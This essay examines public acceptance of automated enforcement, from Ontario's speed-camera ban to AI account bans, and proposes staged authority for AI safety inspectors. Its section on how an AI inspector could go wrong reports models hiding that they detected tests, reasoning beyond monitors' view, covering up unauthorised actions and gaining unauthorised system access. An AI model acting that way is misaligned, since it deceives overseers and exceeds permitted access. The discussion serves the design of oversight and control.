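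More serious decisions got lower ratings. A program that decided on parole scored about 14 points below one that chose which potholes to fix. The gap was still about 10 points when people made these decisions, so most of it had little to do with using a program.

Human oversight raised acceptance most where the stakes were high. Compared with only telling citizens about the program, it added 19 points for parole and 2 for potholes. Across all the decisions, it raised acceptance about as much as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points. Participants gave credit for an overseer even when they were told that a large share of the decisions were still wrong. This is worrying because an agency could gain public acceptance by hiring a reviewer who catches no errors.

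The same researchers ran a similar experiment on decisions by companies, such as whether to hire someone or pay an insurance claim. The option to appeal raised the average rating of bad outcomes from −4 to 18 and barely changed the rating of good ones. But human oversight gave no clear benefit over notice, and in one version it lowered the rating. People may expect different things from companies than from governments, or the effect of oversight may depend on how the question describes it.

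Neither experiment penalised anyone. A participant who spends ten minutes rating invented decisions may react quite differently to a letter demanding money.

### Ontario bans its speed cameras

The Canadian province of Ontario banned speed cameras on 14 November 2025. The Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), a poll of 853 adults taken about two weeks later, found that 49% of residents thought the ban was the wrong move and 38% the right one.

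Cities had been using the cameras near schools and in other designated safety zones, and there was good evidence that they slowed traffic. Researchers studied 250 Toronto school zones where the city placed mobile cameras between 2020 and 2022. The share of vehicles speeding fell by 45% while a camera was there and returned to its old level once the camera left, according to *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, a summary by SickKids, the children's hospital that led the study. The number going at least 20 km/h over the limit fell by 88%.

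Toronto doubled its speed cameras from 75 to 150 in early 2025. In a survey by the motoring association CAA, the share of Ontario drivers who said they had received a camera ticket rose from 17% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 (insauga, *More drivers report getting speed camera tickets in Ontario*, 2025).

Vandals had been attacking speed cameras in Ontario, and hit one on Toronto's Parkside Drive six times in eight months, according to RED FM's *CAA survey finds 73% of Ontarians support speed cameras*. After vandals cut down 17 cameras in two days, Premier Doug Ford began campaigning against the cameras in earnest. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that his government put a ban on them in a bill to reduce red tape, limited debate on the bill and skipped public hearings.

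Ford called the cameras a "tax grab". Toronto had given this argument some support by paying for its school crossing guards out of the fines. After the ban, Mayor Olivia Chow said the city might have to lay off up to 1,000 people. Crossing guards are a good use of the money, but a city that relies on fines can be accused of needing people to speed.

Sixty percent of those who had voted for Ford's Progressive Conservatives supported the ban, while more than two-thirds of Liberal and New Democratic voters opposed it. The poll cannot show whether Ford influenced his voters' opinion or responded to it.

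The ban also did Ford little political harm. According to Valentin (2025), in *Ontario*, most of the 800 people polled in October disapproved of it, yet his party led by 14 points. People choose a government for many reasons, and a voter who mildly likes speed cameras is unlikely to switch parties over them. A minority that hates the cameras can therefore have more influence than a majority that approves of them.

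Drivers sped up after the ban. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compared speeds at 104 former camera sites:

| Speed | With cameras | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h over the limit | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h over | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more over | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The share of vehicles speeding rose from about 20% to 44%. The city did not compare these streets with others that never had cameras, but the increase fits what happened when the mobile cameras moved on. After five years of cameras, many of these drivers still did not keep to the limit for its own sake.

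It is too early to say whether more people are dying on Toronto's roads since the cameras were removed. The city had 25 fatal crashes in the six months from December 2025, compared with between 16 and 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the latest 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

Houston's voters banned red-light cameras in 2010 by 53% to 47%, but in a later survey of 300 drivers there, 57% favoured them, according to *Most drivers favor red light cameras* by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. Turnout could explain the difference. If 20% of the cameras' supporters and 30% of everyone else had voted, the cameras would have lost by almost exactly 53% to 47%. The survey supports this explanation, since 28% of Houston drivers were strongly opposed, compared with 18% in 14 other cities.

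### Attacks on cameras, and places that got used to them

The most destructive campaigns against cameras have coincided with anger about the policy the cameras enforced. In July 2018 France cut the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. That autumn the yellow vest movement began protesting against fuel taxes and the cost of living. In January 2019 the interior minister said that vandals had damaged or disabled nearly 60% of the country's speed cameras.

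London's mayor extended the city's low-emission zone to the outer suburbs in August 2023. Cameras read number plates, and owners of older, more polluting vehicles have to pay £12.50 for each day they drive in the zone. Police received about 500 reports of stolen or damaged cameras from April to August that year. A driver can avoid a speeding fine by slowing down, but someone who drives to work in an old diesel van can avoid the London charge only by replacing the van or leaving it at home.

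Vandalism shows how angry some people are, but it doesn't show how many people are angry, since a few people with power tools could have cut down the 17 cameras in Toronto.

The British public has come to view speed cameras more favourably. In 2017, 42% of people thought the cameras were mostly there to make money, down from 58% in 2004, according to Road Safety GB's *Survey lifts lid on public attitudes towards road safety* (2018). In the same year, 29% thought there were too many cameras, down from 47% in 2008, and 60% thought they saved lives, up from 42% in 2005.

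Familiarity may have caused this change, but in 2007 the government had also stopped letting local camera partnerships recover their costs from fines. Many people remain sceptical. The RAC Foundation's *Four in five people doubt speed camera effectiveness* (2018) reports another British survey in which 83% doubted that the cameras were effective, because drivers speed up again afterwards, and 57% saw them as a way to raise money. The two surveys probably worded their questions about money differently, so the gap between 42% and 57% is not good evidence that opinion changed.

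### American disputes over AI cameras

*Survey-Based Evaluation of Public Perceptions of Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that 25 of the 50 US states have fully or partly banned speed cameras, yet support in surveys is high. In the paper's own survey, 71% of 502 drivers in Georgia supported speed cameras in school zones, at a time when state legislators were considering whether to abolish them. The sample probably overstates support in Georgia as a whole, because the researchers recruited openly online and through a school-safety programme, and about three-quarters of the respondents had a university degree. But the paper also cites a national survey of 1,504 drivers with the same result.

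New types of camera have led to disputes over tickets and footage. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets local governments use AI cameras to catch drivers who ignore stop signs and pedestrian crossings. *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a driver who received several tickets and got three of them withdrawn by writing to the company. She found this frustrating but still thought the cameras were needed. Others worried about where the footage went. The supplier, Obvio, says that footage stays on the camera unless the software finds a violation, and that police approve each ticket.

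Plate readers raise a different concern because they record everyone who drives past, including people who have broken no rule. In Cleveland, Ohio, the group Flock No campaigned against renewing the city's contract with the company Flock for 100 cameras. The mayor wanted to renew it but left the decision to the city council, which had not decided by mid-June 2026. In *Traffic cameras*, Techdirt, a technology blog strongly opposed to the cameras, quotes a local columnist who defends them. He wants machines to punish bad drivers, but concedes that plate readers, which police use to find particular vehicles, do not detect speeding or red-light running.

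People can reasonably accept a speed camera and reject a plate reader. Trust in a speed camera depends on what happens to offenders, but a plate reader also records everyone else, so trust in it depends on who can search those records.

### Why some people reject cameras

Opponents of red-light cameras give several reasons, and no single one dominates. *Attitudes toward red light camera enforcement in cities with camera programs* reports a survey of 3,111 drivers in 14 large American cities. Two-thirds favoured the cameras, and a little more than a quarter opposed them. Among opponents, 26% said cameras make mistakes, 26% said they are about money, 19% said they make roads less safe, and 17% said they invade privacy. People could give more than one reason, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones, since drivers may not want to tell a researcher that they enjoy driving fast.

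Even rare errors can end a programme, as when England withdrew its motorway cameras after a fault in about 0.04% of activations. But errors played little part in the argument over Ontario's cameras, so accuracy alone would not have saved them. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an AI system can perform well and still face a crisis of acceptance if people can't see who made its rules, understand the reasons for its decisions or have those decisions reviewed.

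More people suspect that the cameras are there to raise money than oppose them. Seek Your Sounds' *Toronto, GTA residents split on key issues* reports a Toronto poll in which 46% agreed with Ford that the cameras were a "municipal cash grab", but more than 60% opposed the ban. Some people must therefore have believed the cameras were a cash grab and still opposed banning them, as in Northern Ireland. The suspicion probably matters most when a politician needs a respectable argument for abolishing cameras that some voters dislike for other reasons.

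Public support for cameras seems to depend a great deal on which rule they enforce, and in part on whether people think breaking it is dangerous. In the 14 cities, only 41% favoured using cameras against drivers who turn right on red illegally, compared with two-thirds for red-light cameras in general. The cameras and the cities were the same, and so were any worries about errors, revenue and privacy, but many drivers presumably see rolling through a right turn as harmless. In Maryland, 86% of people supported speed cameras in school zones and 62% supported them on residential streets.

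In Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios's survey of 1,168 Australian drivers, people reported less speeding if they thought the speeding law reflected their moral values and that obeying it was right. Their views on whether the cameras were fair or effective did not predict how often they reported speeding. The survey cannot prove that belief in the law slows people down, since people who enjoy speeding have a reason to reject the law. But it suggests that making cameras fairer may do little to get people to obey a limit they think is wrong.

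People's dislike of a rule is hard to separate from the inconvenience of obeying it. In *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, Wells (2008) studied how drivers caught by British speed cameras viewed them. Many thought the cameras were unfair because some limits were unreasonable and the cameras ignored the circumstances. They may have been right about some roads, but their recent fines may also have influenced their views. In a later review, *Getting around and getting on*, Wells observes that academics write mostly about Big Brother and civil liberties, while much resistance to enforcement technology is routine and self-interested. In Ontario, 46% of drivers said they avoid roads with speed cameras, according to Muskoka411's *CAA Study Finds More Drivers Are Slowing Down For Speed Cameras*.

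An enforcer can sometimes change opponents' minds. The Georgia paper describes a study of 203 Minnesota drivers, 103 of whom opposed speed cameras at first. After going through the study's materials, nearly half of those opponents had changed their opinion at least somewhat, while 54 had not. The paper does not report whether the change lasted.

### Would people accept heavier sanctions?

Nobody knows whether people who accept an automated £100 fine would also accept a machine that suspends their licence, stops their benefits or closes their workplace. Most surveys on automated enforcement are about traffic cameras, and they measure general opinion rather than the reactions of people who have just lost something important.

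People may accept small fines because the procedure seems fair. If so, they could also accept heavier sanctions imposed through an equally fair procedure. Or they may accept small fines because they are not worth arguing about, and acceptance would then fall sharply as the stakes rose. Both explanations would produce the same survey results for speed cameras.

The known cases of heavy sanctions (Robodebt, Michigan's fraud findings and the Dutch benefit accusations) all caused outrage, but thousands of people were also wrongly accused. We cannot tell from these cases how the public would react to a system that imposed equally severe penalties but was nearly always right.

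To test this more directly, researchers could describe the same detector to every participant, with the same error rate and right of appeal, and randomly vary whether a violation leads to a £100 fine, a six-month driving ban or the closure of a business. They could also vary whether a person hears the case before or after the penalty takes effect. An agency could survey people it had penalised, including those who paid without appealing, and check a year later whether they had broken the rule again.

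## Giving AI systems authority over safety rules

A machine with the power to close a workplace would usually need to do more than read a sensor, because safety law contains many vague standards. For example, a camera cannot judge whether an employer has met a duty to keep equipment in adequate repair. An AI agent working with little supervision could attempt much more of an inspector's job than a sensor or camera can.

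### What an agent adds to a detector

When chlorine at a chemical plant passes a set level, a gas detector can only sound an alarm. An AI agent with the same reading could open the maintenance records, find that the plant had postponed replacing a valve three times, ask the manager why, and compare the answer with the plant's purchase orders. It could then judge whether the postponements amount to inadequate maintenance and whether this plant needs a visit sooner than a nearby one.

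Choosing whom to pursue may be the most valuable of these abilities. The regulator in Gujarat chose far better than chance even with poor information. An AI agent could read every plant's file before choosing, which no inspector has time to do.

Some elements of giving AI systems authority over safety rules already exist. Kolt notes that AI agents can interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". That count covers all government work, not only enforcement.

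### How an AI inspector could go wrong

Suppose 50 human inspectors cover ten plants each, and each inspector has a 2% chance of misreading the drawing of a new type of valve. On average, one inspector gets it wrong and ten plants receive a bad decision. If one model covers all 500 plants with the same 2% chance of error, the average is still ten bad decisions, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 500. Wrongly closing ten plants is a nuisance, but closing 500 on the same day could leave waterworks without chlorine. Kolt warns more generally that AI agents could make legal doctrine "centralized and brittle". However, a shared mistake is quick to correct once somebody finds it.

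The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, so a plant that disputes the justification may be arguing about something that had no effect on the decision. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. An AI inspector's report could similarly leave out something that influenced its decision, such as an old accusation against the plant's owner.

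Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes Anthropic's research into what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

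The companies under inspection also supply much of what the agent reads. A company could learn which phrases in a maintenance report make the agent less suspicious, and use them whether or not anyone did the maintenance. Companies can fool human inspectors too, but wording that works on one model works at every plant that model inspects. A regulator can guard against this by comparing the reports with evidence the company does not control, such as readings from a government sensor or findings from a surprise visit.

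Finally, the agent's aims may be wrong. Developers use alignment training to make a model pursue the aims they intend, but Lindsey writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that treated every plant fairly in testing might therefore act differently at an unfamiliar kind of plant. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

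After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI agent given the narrow task of finding violations might pursue it too hard, treating ambiguous records as proof or opening files it had no right to see. The models in those tests were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often an AI inspector in normal use would misbehave.

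Human officials can have bad aims too, but a corrupt official like Chicago's John Bills usually wants money, and investigators have long experience tracing payments. They have much less experience finding out why a model treated one company more harshly than another.

### Account bans at an AI company

AI companies already enforce rules against their own users partly by machine. Anthropic relies on detection systems and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, and can warn, suspend or ban an account. Its figures for the first half of 2026 are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Earlier figures are in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the campaign website No AI Lockout reproduces those for late 2025 in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

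| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold from the previous six months, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Detection may have become less accurate, or the people deciding appeals may have become more generous. The company may also be counting different things. Its 2025 reports cover bans for breaking the usage policy, but the 2026 report also includes bans for breaking other terms of service and the policy on which countries may use its products. Enforcing rules about where users live probably leads to different mistakes than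 enforcing rules about dangerous content.

The true error rate probably lies between 0.4% and 11%. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans. The rate would be 11%, or about 1.2 million mistakes, if the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones. That is probably far too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic's report includes no random re-check of bans that would narrow the range.

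The company has published error rates for some of its classifiers, models that sort content into categories. In 2025 it reported that classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. In early 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. If ten messages in every million are dangerous, a classifier that blocks 0.05% of all messages blocks 500 per million, and at least 490 of those are harmless. This is tolerable because a user can rephrase a harmless question and carry on, but it would do serious harm if every block also led to a ban.

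Some of Anthropic's detection involves hardly any judgement. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Matching files against known abuse images produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list produced 2,018. A match leaves little doubt about what the file is, but the classifier's findings depend more on judgement, so they need more checking before anyone acts on them.

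### Whether agencies lose their expertise

Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies undermine their own authority by giving up their expertise to software. Their argument is strongest where officials do not understand the system they use.

Arkansas is one example. In 2016 the state stopped relying on nurses' visits to decide how much home care disabled people needed, and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced one man's care because he had no "foot problems", although his foot had been amputated, which a visiting nurse would have noticed. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that they often lacked the expertise to find its errors.

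Calo and Citron distinguish this from hiring a contractor, whose employees can still understand the subject, give reasons and adapt to a new situation. The software Calo and Citron studied could do none of these things. This part of their argument applies less well to current AI agents, which can read a case file, discuss it and respond to new facts, and would probably have asked about the amputee.

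But the agency can still lose its own expertise. Michigan expected software to eliminate 400 jobs at its unemployment agency, a third of the staff. If a safety inspectorate dismissed a third of its chemical engineers because an AI agent could do their work, it would have fewer people who could recognise a plausible but wrong explanation, and it would find it harder to take the work back if the agent failed.

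Calo and Citron acknowledge that their cases come from lawsuits and so may be the worst examples, or a small part of a larger problem. They also accept that officials could learn to understand their systems and keep some discretion, but are sceptical after two decades of evidence.

Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* takes a more hopeful view. He thinks agencies have long needed expertise to regulate complicated technology, but the more expert their decisions become, the harder it is for courts and the public to check them. During a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have dealt with this by checking agencies' procedures, which have grown. The EPA spent three years changing one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page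 introduction.

AI could make it much easier to question the records behind a regulator's decision. A resident worried about a nearby factory could ask an AI system which assumption mattered most to the decision, and what would have happened under a different one. An AI agent could also apply a standard more consistently than 50 inspectors with different habits. A regulator could test this by giving the agent the same file twice with only the company's name changed. This test is difficult to run on a human inspector, who may remember the first file.

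Caputo proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system that records its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amended the rule would require a new public process. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, not because of its expertise. The second proposal would have helped in Victoria, where the government lost track of which software was checking drivers.

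The third depends on the quality of the audits. An auditor who tested only routine cases could approve an inspector that fails at unusual plants, and a court that deferred to the audit would then protect the mistake. Caputo expects any such scheme to need field-specific testing and safeguards. Calo and Citron's objection also applies again, because the agency needs experts to identify unusual plants.

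### Conditions for delegation

Legislatures have already had to work out how to give power to bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to suggest when people could delegate decisions to AI. Caputo was writing about the governance of AI itself and calls his analysis preliminary, but the conditions suit an AI acting as a safety inspector quite well.

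The first is a limited purpose. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A purpose as broad as "keep the public safe" would let an AI inspector do almost anything. A narrower purpose, such as "stop the flow of raw material if the reactor may be losing its cooling", makes clear to the inspector, the company and a court what the power is for.

Some decisions should stay with people, or at least under their close direction. Caputo's examples are the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI. At a chemical plant, an agent might estimate the chance of an explosion, but elected officials or their appointees would decide what chance is high enough to stop work.

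American agencies must also give their true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones they came up with later. Courts can check whether an agency considered the evidence even when they cannot judge the science. Caputo hopes that people will be able to check an AI's reasons better than a human official's, by monitoring its written reasoning and studying its internal activity. The trend Lindsey describes makes monitoring written reasoning less promising and studying internal activity more important.

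A regulator can also check an agent's stated reason for a decision by rerunning the case with that reason removed, which nobody can do with an official. Suppose an agent stops a plant and its explanation cites a faulty pump. If the agent still stops the plant when the case is rerun with a working pump, the fault was not needed for the decision. There may have been a second good reason, but the explanation should have included that one too.

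Caputo's fourth condition is public participation, because the people affected often know things the agency does not. Night-shift workers may know that an alarm has been broken for months, and neighbours may have noticed a smell. An AI inspector could read thousands of such reports, and Caputo would require it to take them into account and respond.

Finally, he suggests that an accountable person might approve the most important decisions, such as a new risk threshold. This approval offers weaker protection if the person has no time or independent evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds the legal point that technical controls can limit what an agent can reach but do not settle under whose authority it acts. For example, a password that lets an agent close a valve does not establish whether anybody had the right to give it that power, or who is liable if it closes the wrong valve.

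### Acting before a catastrophe

Most of these conditions take time to meet, and some disasters may not allow that time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and punishing them afterwards would be too late to save their victims. Bostrom argues that preventing the use of such a technology could require monitoring almost everyone.

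He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software watches for suspicious activity. He does not recommend building this now, and he recognises that a government could use such a system to oppress people. He claims only that if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation, even a severe loss of privacy could be the lesser harm.

That claim is hard to reject if one accepts its premise, but it supports some powers much better than others. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder, and the software detects all of them while wrongly flagging 0.01% of everyone else. It flags about 800,000 innocent people, so only about one in 800 of those it flags is guilty. Questioning everyone flagged might be justified, but imprisoning them all would be monstrous, and unnecessary if a question or a search could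 reveal which of them were dangerous. In Bostrom's imagined system, too, an alert goes first to a person, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view.

The argument from catastrophe is that an enforcer may act on weak evidence because waiting could be fatal. That reason no longer applies once a temporary hold has stopped the dangerous activity. The enforcer can then take a week or a month to establish what happened before it fines anyone. A fine would not deter someone prepared to destroy a city, and a delay of that length hardly weakens its deterrent effect on a company.

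The law may have the same effect. Caputo notes that in 2024 the US Supreme Court moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to courts and juries, which machines could not replace without a change in the law.

A hold is reversible only if it ends, and one that lasts for years can do as much damage as a criminal sentence, without a trial. The American No-Fly List, which prevents people from boarding planes, is formally a preventive measure, not a punishment. In November 2004 the government put Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect and academic, on the list by mistake. Calo and Citron recount that officers arrested and detained her, and that she could not return to the United States. Ten years later a judge concluded that she should never have been on the list. For much of that time, the government would not tell people whether they were on it.

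For many industrial dangers, enforcers can also monitor much less than Bostrom's scenario requires. Large chemical plants, for example, are few, and their owners already need permits and expect inspectors. Watching these plants closely would not require anyone to wear a camera, though it would not help against someone building a weapon at home.

### Pausing a chemical plant for an hour

A hypothetical plant makes a solvent by slowly adding one chemical to another in a large reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and if the cooling fails while the chemical is still flowing in, the reactor can burst. A conventional safety system already stops the flow when the reactor reaches a fixed temperature. An AI inspector works alongside it and looks for signs of a problem before that point.

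One night the temperature is still within its limit but rising faster than usual. The agent checks the maintenance log, where a technician has noted a noisy cooling pump. Two flow sensors give different readings. The agent estimates a 2% chance that the cooling is failing and will cause a serious accident. It closes the valve that adds the chemical and leaves the cooling and stirring on. It then calls the plant's engineer and a government inspector and sends them the readings and the log entry.

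Suppose an hour's pause costs the company $20,000 and an accident would do $50 million of damage. Under the threshold formula for sanctions, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A 2% chance easily justifies the pause. Closing the plant for 90 days would cost about $43 million at the same hourly rate and would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about 46%, so a 2% chance is far too low to justify it.

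The pause also gives the engineer an hour to gather better evidence. If the engineer finds that a flow sensor has failed and the pump works, the plant restarts. If the pump is failing, the human inspector can extend the pause and later consider a fine. The agent cannot extend the pause or immediately order another, because 24 one-hour pauses in a row would close the plant for a day.

Pausing a process can itself be dangerous. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. A plant's engineers therefore need to define the safe way to pause each process before the agent gets any power over it. Some processes may have no safe way to pause, and for those the agent should only call a person.

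The total number of pauses matters too. An agent that checks 500 plants every hour makes 4.38 million checks a year. Even if only 0.01% of them produce a false alarm, the agent would cause 438 unnecessary pauses a year, costing $8.8 million. If it prevents one $50 million accident every five years, it saves an average of $10 million a year, so the programme is just worth running. But if one pause in 10,000 causes an accident of the same size, the expected cost rises by $2.2 million a year, and the programme costs more than it saves.

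Compensating a company for a wrong pause would give the regulator a reason to care about false alarms. The regulator should also limit how many plants the agent can pause at once, perhaps to five, unless a person approves more. A faulty update could then stop at most five plants at once instead of 500. In an emergency affecting many plants, such as an earthquake, an official could lift the limit in a minute or two.

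### Widening authority by stages

Utah is testing a way to give an AI system more authority as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The pilot runs for a year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

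The pilot is too new to show whether this works, but we can estimate from the number of patients how much each stage could establish. A system that made mistakes with 3% of patients would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in the first 100. A system that made mistakes with 0.6% of patients would have about the same chance of making none in 500. An error rate that low may be good enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using.

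An enforcement version would need an extra stage at the start, in which the agent makes decisions that have no effect.

| Stage | Who can pause a plant | What the regulator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Human inspectors | Which plants the agent and the inspectors would each have paused, working separately, and who was right |
| Approval first | A person, on the agent's advice | How many planted mistakes the person rejects, and how long approval takes |
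| Review within the hour | The agent | False alarms, missed dangers and the time taken to restart |
| Sampled review | The agent, with a person still reviewing each pause | Errors in a random sample of the plants it left running |

In Utah, sampling reduces the doctors' work. At a chemical plant, a person has to review every pause to decide whether the plant can safely restart, so sampling is most useful for cases where the agent did nothing.

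The regulator could measure false alarms quickly. To have reasonable confidence that they occur in fewer than 0.01% of checks, it would need about 30,000 checks without one, which 500 plants would produce in two and a half days. But those days might all be mild and uneventful, so the agent should also go through a winter, a maintenance shutdown and a change of product.

Missed dangers are much harder to measure, because a year's trial might not include a single real one. The regulator could use records of past accidents and run drills in which engineers simulate a failing pump. An agent that missed 5% of dangers would still catch every one in 60 drills about one time in 20. Since models can sometimes detect a test, the drills should look like ordinary readings and come unannounced during normal work.

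The regulator should also reduce the agent's authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. A new model may be better on average and still make mistakes the old one did not, so the agent would return to the silent trial after a major update. Before each stage starts, the regulator should publish the results the agent must achieve, and the supplier should have no say in whether the agent has achieved them.

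Unlike Nolla's acne patients, who choose to use its service, a plant cannot decline an inspector. The regulator therefore has to check whether some companies are subject to more errors than others. A small plant with old sensors and handwritten records might get several false alarms a year while an equally safe modern plant gets none.

It could also introduce the agent at 250 randomly chosen plants a year before the rest. Explosions would be too rare to compare, so it would count small leaks, emergency repairs and injuries in both groups. The counts should cover parts of the plants that the agent does not monitor, in case managers move risky work there.
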